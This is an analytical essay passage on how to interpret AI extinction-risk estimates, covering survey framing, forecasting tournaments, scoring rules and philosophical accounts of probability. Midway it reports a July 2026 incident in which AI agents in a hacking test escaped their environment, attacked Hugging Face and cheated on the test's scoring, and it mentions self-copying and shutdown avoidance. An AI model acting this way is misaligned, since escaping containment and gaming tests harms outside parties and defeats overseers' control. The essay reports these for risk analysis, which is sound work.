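A study connected with the 2022 tournament found a much larger effect. The organisers asked two groups of college graduates how likely extinction from AI was. One group gave a percentage. The other first read the odds of some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers are anywhere near as sensitive to the format, we can learn little from a median of 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar objection to the framing of the AI Impacts question.

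Grace doubts that the effect carries over. A researcher who really believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably come across other small risks, gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. To her knowledge, researchers have seen the million-fold effect only once. These are good reasons to doubt that people round up from tiny numbers, but many people may still have no settled number until the question suggests a scale.

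Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern. That doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a person can consistently put it at 10% and worry more about deepfakes, though they might need to explain why.

### Differences that come from who answers

The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began, three times the mean among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question from AI Impacts but added a condition that AI development goes unimpeded. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

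The estimates from the 59 safety leaders have the same problem to a lesser degree, since many of them chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories, and these also have this problem. Palisade Research, which organised the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high.

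Selection could affect the AI Impacts surveys too. Only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the averages would be too high. Grace's defence is fairly strong. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not danger, most respondents received $50, and hardly anyone quit when the extinction questions appeared. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They had little reason to use the survey to promote a cause, although they also had little basis for their answer.

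### Disagreement that survives argument

If the spread came only from loose wording and uneven samples, two groups who agreed on a question and talked it through should end up with similar estimates. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and five colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

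The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background papers, writing forecasts, and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well.

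The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would move them in a way that theoretical arguments hadn't, and the concerned group said several more years without one would reassure them. Yet one of the top cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

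Both sides thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group gave 2045 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very capable machine.

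That last disagreement continued into the autumn of 2026. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology. He points out that making a virus takes a precise sequence of steps at the right temperatures, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The difficulty Xing describes would hold back any attacker that has to learn by trial and error. The two camps disagree about how much it would hold back a system much cleverer than a microbiologist, and no laboratory has such a system to test.

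The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. Sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, which included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. So a good part of the disagreement over 2100 is about timing. The rest seems to come from starting assumptions. Sceptics begin from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group begins from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither group could give the other a reason to adopt its reference class.

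The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such deadlock is. But it does cast doubt on the popular explanation that sceptics worry less because they don't know the arguments. The sceptical superforecasters had 80 hours of reading and debate and understood the arguments well enough to restate them, yet their estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many hadn't encountered the basic concepts of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them might worry more if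 they read more, but the pattern could also arise because people who find the arguments unconvincing at first are less likely to go on reading.

### Whether track records can decide

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A single estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone can't be falsified, because it allows for either outcome. The same is true of a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain tomorrow. We trust weather forecasters because they have made thousands of forecasts, and it has rained on about one in ten of the days for which they said 10%. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration.

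Perhaps we should trust the AI estimates of whoever has been right about other things. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had this in mind, and their 2025 accuracy study was the first real chance to try it, with answers known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same. Both did far better than the public, but neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

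Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while experts had given 21% to 44%.

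These results are weak evidence against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction. On the Olympiad alone, the experts gave the actual result nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But multiplying them treats the results as independent, when all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people had thought. Faster progress also doesn't settle what happens once powerful AI exists, which is what the sceptics and the concerned disagree about. Experts can also be too enthusiastic about their own field. On climate technology, subject experts expected plants to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

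The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a test with so few questions, many of them on related topics, could have missed a modest one. Still, the results give no basis for settling the disagreement by picking the most accurate forecasters. The next large batch of questions falls due in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

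### Can a score expose someone who exaggerates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor think waiting for more results won't help. They argue that the usual scoring methods can't detect a forecaster who systematically overstates rare dangers.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. The disaster almost certainly doesn't happen, so the forecaster scores the logarithm of 0.99, about −0.01, while someone who gave the true chance scores almost exactly zero. Exaggerating the risk by a factor of ten thousand therefore lowers the score by only about 0.01. By comparison, a forecaster who honestly gives 50% on a question with even odds scores −0.69 whatever happens.

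Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. One always knows and states the true probability. The other does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it would be about a trillion. They conclude that a forecaster's record can't reveal this kind of exaggeration.

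The contest needs most of those hundred million questions only because of its design. The two forecasters answer different questions, so one may do worse just by drawing harder ones. Only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1%, and on the other ninety-nine the two give identical forecasts. A fairer test would give both forecasters the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%.

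Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate this case. For an event with true probability p, the perfect forecaster's average lead per question over one who always says 1% is close to 0.01 − p + p ln(p/0.01) under the logarithmic score. Averaged over all p from 0 to 0.01, the lead is 0.0025, and its variance is also about 0.0025. After n questions, the expected lead is n/400, with a standard deviation of √n/20. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which happens after about 1,100 questions. Because the events are rare, the distribution is lopsided, and allowing for that raises the number to about 1,400. Under the Brier score, it takes about 1,000 questions.

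A simple count shows why so few questions are enough. Across 1,400 such questions, the forecaster who never goes below 1% expects 14 of the events to happen. The other expects seven, and about seven do. If the true probabilities were instead spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, it would take about 140,000 questions, a hundred times as many, which is hopeless in practice but still far below a hundred million.

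The more a forecaster exaggerates risks, the fewer forecasts it takes to show it. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that is enough to discredit the forecaster. If the forecasts were 1 in 10,000, it would take 30,000 events. A track record can therefore reveal a habit of answering 1% to every alarming question, but it can't confirm that a forecast of one in a million is right.

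A test could detect exaggeration, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that it can't be detected, but no existing record would reveal it. The tournament's organisers could score 38 questions after about three years, and only some of those concerned rare events. A better test could use events such as bank failures, coups and dam collapses, chosen to avoid those that tend to happen together.

The arithmetic doesn't answer their other objection, which is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone with a superb record of calling elections announced that aliens would land within the year, nobody would believe it, because skill at elections has no obvious bearing on aliens. A forecaster who did well on 1,400 rare events would probably have done so by finding out how often each kind of event had happened before, and there is no such record to look up for extinction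 by AI. Success on those events would still be some reason to prefer this forecaster's estimate to a stranger's, since it would show that the forecaster neither alarms easily nor dismisses things easily. Readers would again have to judge how strong a reason that is.

Forecasters have tried to avoid the wait through reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. On some real questions, including the effects of Covid policies, this has worked about as well as scoring against the facts. It relies on participants having no better way to predict the others' answers than working out the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can now start from the tournament's medians, which are public. Later estimates might then agree more closely even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

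Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, and Kauk leaves open whether that reflects any understanding of their own capabilities. He thinks the models were likely repeating what people had written, including published polls. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the models had probably read the surveys, their answers add very little to them.

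### Learning from smaller harms

Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid should cause a global catastrophe, although they have never observed one. They extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to illustrate what AI forecasters lack. However, AI does cause smaller harms that people can count.

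In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is about a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures, 62% and 50%, gives about a 31% chance by 2035, which is soon enough to hold the forecasters to their estimates.

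Such an event would give some evidence of who understands AI accidents, but much less evidence about extinction. A tenth of humanity is about sixteen million times as many people as the fifty killed in the smaller event. Most forecasters also expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a faulty program can shut down a power grid without having goals of its own. The asteroid method works because the same process produces small rocks and large ones. It would fail for AI if the small harms came mostly from bugs and the largest came from systems that deliberately resist control.

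The July 2026 incident is more relevant because it involved systems acting outside their limits. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

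The agents were in contact with each other, so 700 out of 1,200 is one event rather than a rate of 58%, much as a plane crash is one accident however many people it kills. To calculate a rate, we would also need the number of comparable tests in which agents stayed where they were supposed to. Airlines count their uneventful flights, but no public body collects the equivalent figure for AI.

Even so, anyone whose low estimate rested on doubt that AI agents would break out of a test and jointly attack an outside company should now raise that estimate. People who already expected this have less reason to change theirs. The 2023 sceptics had said they would treat demonstrations as evidence, and this was a demonstration of sorts. But the investigators described agents trying to beat a test, which is quite different from agents copying themselves to avoid shutdown.

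How far an estimate should move depends on how much more likely such an incident is if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. If it is twice as likely, an estimate of 0.12% should rise to 0.24%, and one of 20% to 33%. Both sides would have updated correctly on the same incident, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 33. The factor of two is a guess, and the two sides would probably disagree about it.

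Concorde's burst tyres were useful evidence because investigators could trace the damage from one step to the next and count how often it reached a fuel tank. For AI, at least one case of the first step, an escape, is now well documented. No one knows what fraction of such escapes would lead to a system that people couldn't shut down, or what fraction of those systems would kill anyone.

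## Whether a number with no frequency behind it is a probability

Some critics say that a figure such as 10% isn't a probability when nobody can count cases. They rely on an old and respectable view that a probability is a frequency.

### Probability as frequency

John Venn, who posed the puzzle about the Englishman with consumption, held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his conclusion about the shares of boys and girls among births, that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The definition suits plane crashes and house fires, and many scientists still use it.

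Venn's definition gives odd answers when there are few cases. The probability of heads is undefined for a coin that nobody ever tosses, though the coin has a diameter even if nobody measures it. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, its probability of heads is either 0 or 1, however the coin is weighted. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single case. On Venn's definition, its probability is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so LeCun's 0.01%, Yampolskiy's 99% and every figure between them are wrong whatever happens.

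In the 1920s, the mathematician Richard von Mises defined a probability as the frequency that an endless series of trials would approach. Under this definition, single events have no probability. An insurer could state the death rate among men of forty, but not the chance that one particular man of forty would die within the year. By the same reasoning, no probability of dying can be assigned to the passenger in the plane comparison for the flight they are about to board, only death rates for the various groups of flights to which it belongs. Anyone who rejects the AI estimates on this ground must also reject the passenger's probability, which few critics would want to do.

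### Probability as a betting price

In the 1920s and 1930s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately developed an account in which a probability is a person's credence, or degree of belief, so a single event can have one. They measured credences by bets. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.3.

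*Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of betting prices that guarantee a loss. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.51 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.51 that it won't. He thinks a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 51 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both from a bookmaker, he spends $1.02 and collects $1, losing 2 cents whatever the weather. If his credences had added up to 0.98, the bookmaker could have made the same profit by buying the tickets from him.

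Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. De Finetti called credences incoherent if someone could make a Dutch book against them, which is possible if and only if the credences break the rules of probability. The argument doesn't depend on a bookmaker actually offering the bets, because the man is already inconsistent when he values the two tickets at $1.02, since together they are certain to pay exactly $1.

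Bets are an awkward way to measure beliefs about the end of the world, because anyone who bets on it and wins can't collect. One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The stakes are even, but the bet is also a loan. At 5% above inflation, $100 would grow to $189 in those thirteen years, so someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate should accept Caplan's terms if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 6%. Ramsey preferred to work out credences from people's choices in general, and he thought that every decision is in a sense a bet.

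Coherence is a weak requirement. LeCun's 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and Yampolskiy's 99% both meet it, as long as each man gives the remaining probability to there being no catastrophe. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, points out that you could coherently be certain that the sentence you are reading rules the universe, provided you gave zero probability to its not doing so.

Evidence doesn't necessarily bring coherent people closer to agreement either, as the arithmetic for the Hugging Face incident showed. But if LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed as much about a coin as they do about AI, they could settle it by tossing the coin as many times as they liked.

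Ramsey thought a good credence needed more than coherence. He asked how confident someone should be that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and answered that the best credence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. On this account, frequencies are the test of a good credence, though they don't define it. A sensible airline passenger uses accident rates in much the same way. AI catastrophe has no measured frequency, so someone who wants to know whether 10% is a good credence has to look for another test.

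### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that people can have coherent credences about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they deny that governments should act on them. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they think the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. In outline, the argument goes like this:

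1. A forecaster can justify a risk estimate to someone who doubts it only by past cases, by a theory or by personal judgement.
2. No past cases are similar enough to an AI catastrophe.
3. No reliable theory gives a figure for one.
4. Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster's judgement carries no authority for public policy.
5. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree and that there is never one correct reference class. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, with the Industrial Revolution and with accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it. That seems slightly too strong. What happened to large mammals after humans arrived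 is some guide to how weaker species fare beside cleverer ones, which would be relevant if AI ever became cleverer than people. But nobody can derive 10%, or any other figure, from that history without a good deal of guessing, and their argument depends only on that.

To explain what a theory can do, they use a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect on a certain night is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he can predict everything about the search except which bust holds it.

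Real forecasters rarely know so much, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the asteroid estimates come close. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate the danger point, the energy at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Suppose, to take round figures, that the record of small impacts shows them becoming eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, and that the danger point is six such increases above an impact that happens once a year. A global catastrophe would then happen about once every 8⁶, or 262,144, years. Anyone who doubts this estimate can question the eight, the six or the assumption that the pattern continues for larger impacts, and astronomers and physicists have ways of checking all three.

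The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need. Researchers assumed that such a system would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, then guessed that number. Even a correct guess would only help them estimate when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it. A reader commenting under the essay added that asteroids have a natural rate of impact, which we can estimate before asking what people might do about them. Without human activity the risk from AI is zero, so any estimate of it already includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Their actions may in turn depend on the policy that the estimate is supposed to inform.

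The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates that rest on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave, and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Some forecasters thought AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A superb track record could make up for a lack of reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record is relevant to this question. They say a government that acts on a forecast must explain the odds, unlike a tipster at the Kentucky Derby.

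They concede that giving a probability to a unique event isn't wrong in principle, but they object that these particular estimates have too little basis. They accept that this could change, though they don't expect it to.

### Two replies

Scott Alexander argues for assigning probabilities to unique events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He begins with the vagueness of ordinary language. If a team of experts thinks a Mars landing before 2050 is unlikely, a space agency will want to know how unlikely, because the word could mean 5% or 25% and the agency might plan differently for each.

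Alexander then describes Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose figures are well calibrated. Other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the figures go up and down sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on them would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If the team gives an event 17% and someone still insists that this isn't a probability, he suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it in the same way.

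Alexander wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor, but he rejects their premise that judgement alone carries no authority. He thinks a well-informed person's estimate of 20% deserves as much attention as the same person's opinion in words. He compares Bengio's 20% for a global catastrophe caused by AI to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming, which isn't an argument but is evidence that well-informed people have found some arguments convincing. He also doesn't separate judgement sharply from theory, because a problem usually has more than one possible model and someone has to decide informally how far to trust each.

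He is right about the models, and presumably about asteroids too. The comparison with climatologists is weaker, because they largely agree with one another and their papers contain models that other scientists have tested. The arguments behind Bengio's figure differ from those behind LeCun's. The Samotsvety example also concerns questions such as whether a president will be impeached, whose answers come soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

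Alexander says that a person with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, which seems to be wrong. Hájek describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If that is all you know, the chance that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2 if you treat all lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if you treat all face areas as equally likely, and 1/8 if you treat all volumes as equally likely. Similarly, someone who divides the future into extinction and survival gets 50% for extinction, while someone who divides it into extinction, disempowerment, muddling through and prosperity gets 25%. Alexander doesn't need this claim, since, as he says, nobody is that ignorant. We all know, for instance, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

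Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor. She mostly grants that AI catastrophe lacks a clear reference class and a numerical theory, but argues that judgement can still be a basis for policy. Governments have to think about the risk of nuclear war, although nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. They also have to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, and she doesn't see why the best-measured risk should come first when it is also very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor also make estimates of their own. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman reasonably asks by how much, since no frequency or tested theory supports that claim either.

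Hickman's best example of useful judgement is the war in Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, journalists disagreed about whether Russia would invade. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. A government that followed those figures would have had warning. This is only one case, though, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border.

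She also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that we learn more about how the two people see the world from these changes than from their starting estimates.

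But the sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens, is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure for a catastrophe of any origin. A bookmaker could therefore have made a Dutch book against the sceptic from the start. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it helps her case. If the sceptic had said "negligible" before the attack and "a little worrying" after it, nobody could have found the mistake. LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's can each be coherent, but each of them would have to make dozens of other figures agree with his own, which may be difficult.

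The number is therefore a probability in Ramsey and de Finetti's sense, and a policymaker can learn something from it. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this doesn't give it any authority. The two sides are fairly close on what to do about that. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their reasoning with their numbers, and Alexander tells readers to ask if they want to know how much evidence lies behind a number.

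### How much evidence lies behind the number

It is necessary to ask how much someone knows because the probability they give doesn't show it. Alexander gives 50% to heads on a fair coin and also to heads on a coin he suspects is biased, without knowing which way. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes and was never meant to describe how much you know.

A number with no frequency behind it lacks what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but in his view it always adds weight.

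Suppose a coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and two boxers you have never heard of are about to fight. You would probably give 50% to heads on the next toss and 50% to the boxer in the red corner. Then the coin lands heads three times in a row, and the red boxer beats the same opponent three times in a row. A formula from the French mathematician Laplace puts the chance of another success after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 504/1,005, or 50.1%, for the coin and 4/5, or 80%, for the boxer.

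Philosophers call the credence about the coin resilient because new evidence would hardly change it. Resilience makes no difference to a single bet that you must make now, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 50 cents in either case. It matters if you can wait and learn more, since you would learn a lot from another fight and almost nothing from another toss.

Low resilience is no reason to treat a credence as if it were lower. Suppose a researcher's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%, and she expects next year's experiments to change it a great deal. If she is coherent, the credences she might move to, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average 10%. For example, she might see an 80% chance of moving to 2% and a 20% chance of moving to 42%. If she thought the experiments were certain to lower her credence, she should have lowered it already.

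In the 2023 study of disagreement, eight weeks of reading and debate moved neither group's AI estimates far, though one would expect estimates with so little evidence behind them to move easily. Arguments aren't the same as new observations, so those credences may be less resilient than they looked. A credence can also stay put because its holder fits each new fact into a settled view of how the world works. An observer who sees only that a credence is stable can't tell whether the cause is that kind of stubbornness or a large body of evidence, such as a thousand coin tosses.

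Narayanan and Kapoor touch on this when they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who separate an estimate from the confidence people should have in it. Their three tests for that confidence are whether the estimate has a sound basis in evidence, whether reasonable people's opinions fall within a narrow range, and how far new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasts do badly on the first two.

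### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think that giving a single number is a mistake when the evidence is thin enough. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) explains their view with the example of a stranger who pulls things out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should be 54% confident that the next will be toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that the right response to such unspecific evidence is an imprecise credence, which covers every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mark Kaplan agrees, and calls the demand for one exact figure "the sin of false precision". For the toothpaste, an imprecise credence might run from 10% to 80%.

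Someone with this credence would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on toothpaste and would sell one for 80 cents or more. At prices in between, they could reasonably trade or refuse.

Elga thinks this freedom leads to foolish choices. He imagines offering you two bets, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, and you learn nothing about the bag in between.

| | Next object is toothpaste | Next object is something else |
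|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence will take at least one of them, because Bet A is favourable if toothpaste is less than 60% likely and Bet B is favourable if it is more than 40% likely. But for someone whose credence spans 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Both bets are therefore optional, so this person may turn down both and miss a certain $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences.

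Elga rejects several ways to avoid this result. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45. (Applied to Hinton's remark that the chance of AI taking control is above 1% and below 99%, the midpoint rule would turn an admission of ignorance into a 50% risk estimate.) A second way is to say that turning down Bet A narrows your credence, so that you then have to accept Bet B. By that reasoning, putting on a raincoat would have to make you more confident of rain, although your choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. A third is to plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. To someone who cares only about money, though, Bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not anyone offered Bet A first.

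The best reply is one that Elga himself later accepted, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose you look ahead and choose the option whose lowest expected value anywhere in your range is highest. If you refuse Bet A, you will then refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is a loss of $7.50, and you will end with nothing. If you accept Bet A, you will accept Bet B too, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of minus $5. So you accept both and collect the $5 without making your credence any more precise.

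A drawback of this rule, which Elga also mentions, is that it sometimes makes people pay to avoid learning something. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of your sight, and you can take a bet that wins $15 for heads and loses $10 for tails. Your credence in heads is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth $2.50 to you and you would take it. A friend who has seen the coin and looked into the stranger's bag offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with toothpaste or tails without. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as toothpaste, so your credence in heads spreads out to between 10% and 80%. If they don't, it spreads out to between 20% and 90%. Either way, the lowest expected value of the bet becomes negative and you will refuse it. Knowing this in advance, you would pay up to $2.50 for your friend to say nothing. Someone with exact credences who maximises expected value never pays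 to avoid information in this way.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's conclusion on more general grounds. They argue that he assumes too much about what rationality requires over a series of choices, and that people with imprecise credences can choose sensibly in such a series. The dispute is still open, but Elga's original argument no longer seems to prove that everyone must have an exact probability for AI catastrophe.

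The ends of a range can be as hard to justify as a single number. Hinton's range starts at 1%, which excludes LeCun's 0.01%, but he has no more records to support that lower end than he would have to support a single estimate of 10%. Elga mentions that some philosophers would make the ends vague as well, which is honest but doesn't help anyone decide. Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe ran from 1% to 99% would pay no more than a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if one happens, and would sell the ticket for no less than 99 cents. Almost any decision about AI would be reasonable for them unless they adopted a further rule, such as judging each option by its lowest expected value.

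## Whether everyday comparisons make AI estimates look too precise

Most people hear AI risk described with a single figure, often 10%, and a comparison to a plane crash, rather than as a range from 1% to 99%. Critics complain that this makes the figure seem more precise than it is. Separating precision from accuracy and calibration helps in judging that complaint.

Precision is how specific a statement is. A bathroom scale that shows 71.43 kg is more precise than one that shows 71 kg. Accuracy is how close a statement is to the truth. If the first scale reads five kilos too heavy, it is inaccurate despite its extra decimal places. Calibration is how closely the probabilities in a set of forecasts match how often the events occur. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which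 days to take an umbrella.

An author can state the probability of AI catastrophe as precisely as they like, but nobody can check the estimate's accuracy beforehand, and a single forecast is not enough to judge calibration. False precision means presenting a number in a way that suggests firmer evidence than there is. Extra decimal places can do this, but so can a round figure such as 10%, which a listener may take for a measurement.

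### The charge

The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Listeners know that figures for plane crashes come from counting crashes and flights.
2. A speaker who compares AI to a plane gives them an AI figure in the same form, often in the same breath.
3. Listeners therefore assume that the AI figure has the same kind of evidence behind it.
4. It doesn't, so the comparison makes the AI figure look better founded than it is.

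The first premise is true, but it matters less for the usual plane comparison because the 10% in that comparison isn't an accident rate. Listeners may instead carry over to AI their trust in aircraft engineers. The charge of false precision fits better when the speaker quotes a real accident rate next to the AI figure.

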